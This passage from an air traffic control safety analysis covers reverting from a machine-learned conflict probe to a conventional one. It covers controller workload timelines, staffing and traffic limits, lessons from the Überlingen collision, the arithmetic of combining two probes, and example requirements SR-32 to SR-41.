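| Time | Event | Tactical controller's workload |
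|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | SR-15 raises an alarm because departures are climbing 300 feet a minute more slowly than predicted | 67% |
| 14:03 | The supervisor finds that the conventional probe's error is slightly larger, because it also assumes the usual mass | 67% |
| 14:05 | The supervisor withdraws predictions for departures, and both displays mark these flights "no valid prediction" | 92% |
| 14:06 | The supervisor asks the airport to the south for one departure every six minutes instead of every three | 92% |
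| 14:08 | The airport applies the new spacing | 92% |
| 14:23 | The first flights under the new spacing reach the sector, 15 minutes after take-off | 92%, starting to fall |
| 14:30 | The last of the earlier departures have climbed through the sector | 68% |

Although the supervisor acts quickly, the tactical controller is still overloaded for about 25 minutes, because nobody can recall the flights already in the air. SR-16 does not help here either, because it excuses the supervisor from reverting when the conventional probe is worse but does not specify what to do instead.

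One solution is to keep another pair of controllers on call. If they arrive at 14:10 and need two minutes to take over, the supervisor can split the sector at 14:12, so the overload lasts seven minutes. De Rooij and colleagues report that a routine handover at Maastricht takes no more than one or two minutes. Handing over half of an overloaded sector would probably take longer.

The provider could instead accept only 15 departures an hour in normal operation. Losing the predictions would then raise the workload to 80%, which a controller might sustain for 25 minutes. This limit would give up some of the capacity the learned probe was meant to provide, so a provider has to decide before introducing the probe whether to accept fewer flights or provide more staff.

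A workload limit should account for the extra tasks that a technical problem creates, as well as the number of flights. Traffic over Zurich was light on the night of the Überlingen collision, but the BFU describes one controller working at two workstations with different radio frequencies, while the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres were switched off and a backup telephone system did not work. He told one crew to descend a minute too late to keep the two aircraft separated.

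Planned work makes this easier, because the provider can prepare for it. In *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report*, written for EUROCONTROL, Johnson notes that the BFU offers little guidance on assessing the risk before such work begins. For the example sector, the assessment should list every function that controllers will lose and who will cover each one.

### Automatic or human decisions

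Software should make the switch to conventional tools for a single flight. This decision recurs many times an hour, affects few warnings, and must be made too quickly for a supervisor who oversees several sectors. Software can also replace a learned probe that has stopped running, since controllers are no longer getting warnings from it.

A probe that is still running but has become less accurate is a harder case. Automatic reversion would not depend on someone noticing the alarm, so it would address UCA-2 directly. But it could replace the list in the middle of a difficult conflict, or switch to a conventional probe with the same fault. A supervisor can choose a calmer moment and arrange for fewer flights first, unless they are busy or absent. At Zurich, controllers on the night shift took over some of the supervisor's duties without training for them.

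Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2022) suggest basing such decisions on how well an operator will probably perform after returning to manual work, instead of waiting for signs of strain. They studied workload, fatigue and trust in automation as possible predictors. A prediction of poor performance could help a supervisor decide when to call in more staff, but it would be a poor reason to leave a faulty probe in use, because tired controllers are also less likely to notice what the probe has missed.

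A deadline combines the strengths of both approaches. After an alarm, the supervisor has ten minutes to revert to the conventional probe, postpone the reversion, or withdraw some of the predictions. If the supervisor does nothing, the software switches to the conventional probe, provided that the probe has performed better on the same flights.

### Showing both probes at once

Running both probes on the controllers' displays at all times would avoid the risk of a faulty switchover, but their warnings would be difficult to combine. Suppose the learned probe misses 5% of conflicts and the conventional one misses 15%. Listing every aircraft pair that either probe flags would reduce the misses to 0.75% if the two failed independently. If the conventional probe also missed every conflict that the learned one missed, the combined list would still miss 5%. This could easily happen with slow climbs,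 since both probes may assume the same climb rate.

The controllers would also get more false alerts. If the learned probe gives 100 alerts a day and the conventional one gives 150, with 50 in common, the combined list has 200. With 20 conflicts a day, at most 9% of those alerts would be correct, compared with 16% for the learned probe alone. Listing only the pairs that both probes flag would shorten the list but miss at least 15% of conflicts. The Zurich conflict detector also missed conflicts when both of its models had to agree.

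For the example sector, it is better to run both the learned and conventional probes but display only one. The hidden probe then stays current, engineers can compare the two for every flight, and the display can mark exactly which warnings change at a reversion.

### Example requirements

| No. | Subject | Requirement | Responsible | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR-32 | Shared faults | With each alarm, the supervisor's display shall show both probes' errors and warning times for the same flights, and any faulty input they share. | Engineers | Feed the same fault into both probes |
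| SR-33 | Current fallback | The conventional probe shall run continuously, and every change to routes, sectors or aircraft types shall reach both probes on the same day. | Engineers | Weekly comparison of the two databases |
| SR-34 | Repeated switching | After reversion, the learned probe shall stay off the displays until the next change of shift, unless the conventional probe fails. | Supervisor | Audit of the switching log |
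| SR-35 | Changed warnings | Both displays shall switch at the same radar return, restore hidden pairs, and keep and mark the old warnings until a controller removes them. | Engineers | Replay LS-24 in the simulator |
| SR-36 | Practice | Each controller shall use the conventional probe for four hours a month in quiet traffic, and search for ten simulated conflicts without a probe every six months. | Supervisor | Review training if controllers overlook nine or more of 400 conflicts |
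| SR-37 | Traffic limit | Within 5 minutes of withdrawing predictions for departures, the supervisor shall have the airport limit them to ten an hour. | Supervisor | Unannounced exercise with the airport |
| SR-38 | Staff on call | Whenever more than 15 departures an hour are due, two further controllers shall be able to take over part of the sector within 10 minutes. | Supervisor | Timed exercise |
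| SR-39 | STCA | No reversion shall change STCA's software, its settings or the connection that carries its alerts. | Engineers | Trigger an STCA alert at each level of reversion |
| SR-40 | Missed alarm | If the supervisor has not responded within 10 minutes, the software shall switch to the conventional probe, provided that it has smaller errors and earlier warnings for the same flights. | Engineers | Leave an alarm unanswered in an exercise |
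| SR-41 | Planned work | Before technical work begins, the supervisor shall tell controllers every function they will lose, and each controller shall repeat the list back. | Supervisor | Audit of recorded briefings |

SR-36 requires controllers to use the weaker tool for a few hours a month, which is why it specifies quiet traffic. Under SR-34, a false alarm early in a shift may also leave controllers working for hours with the less accurate probe. If that happens often, the test team should reconsider the alarm limit under SR-30 rather than let the supervisor switch back sooner.
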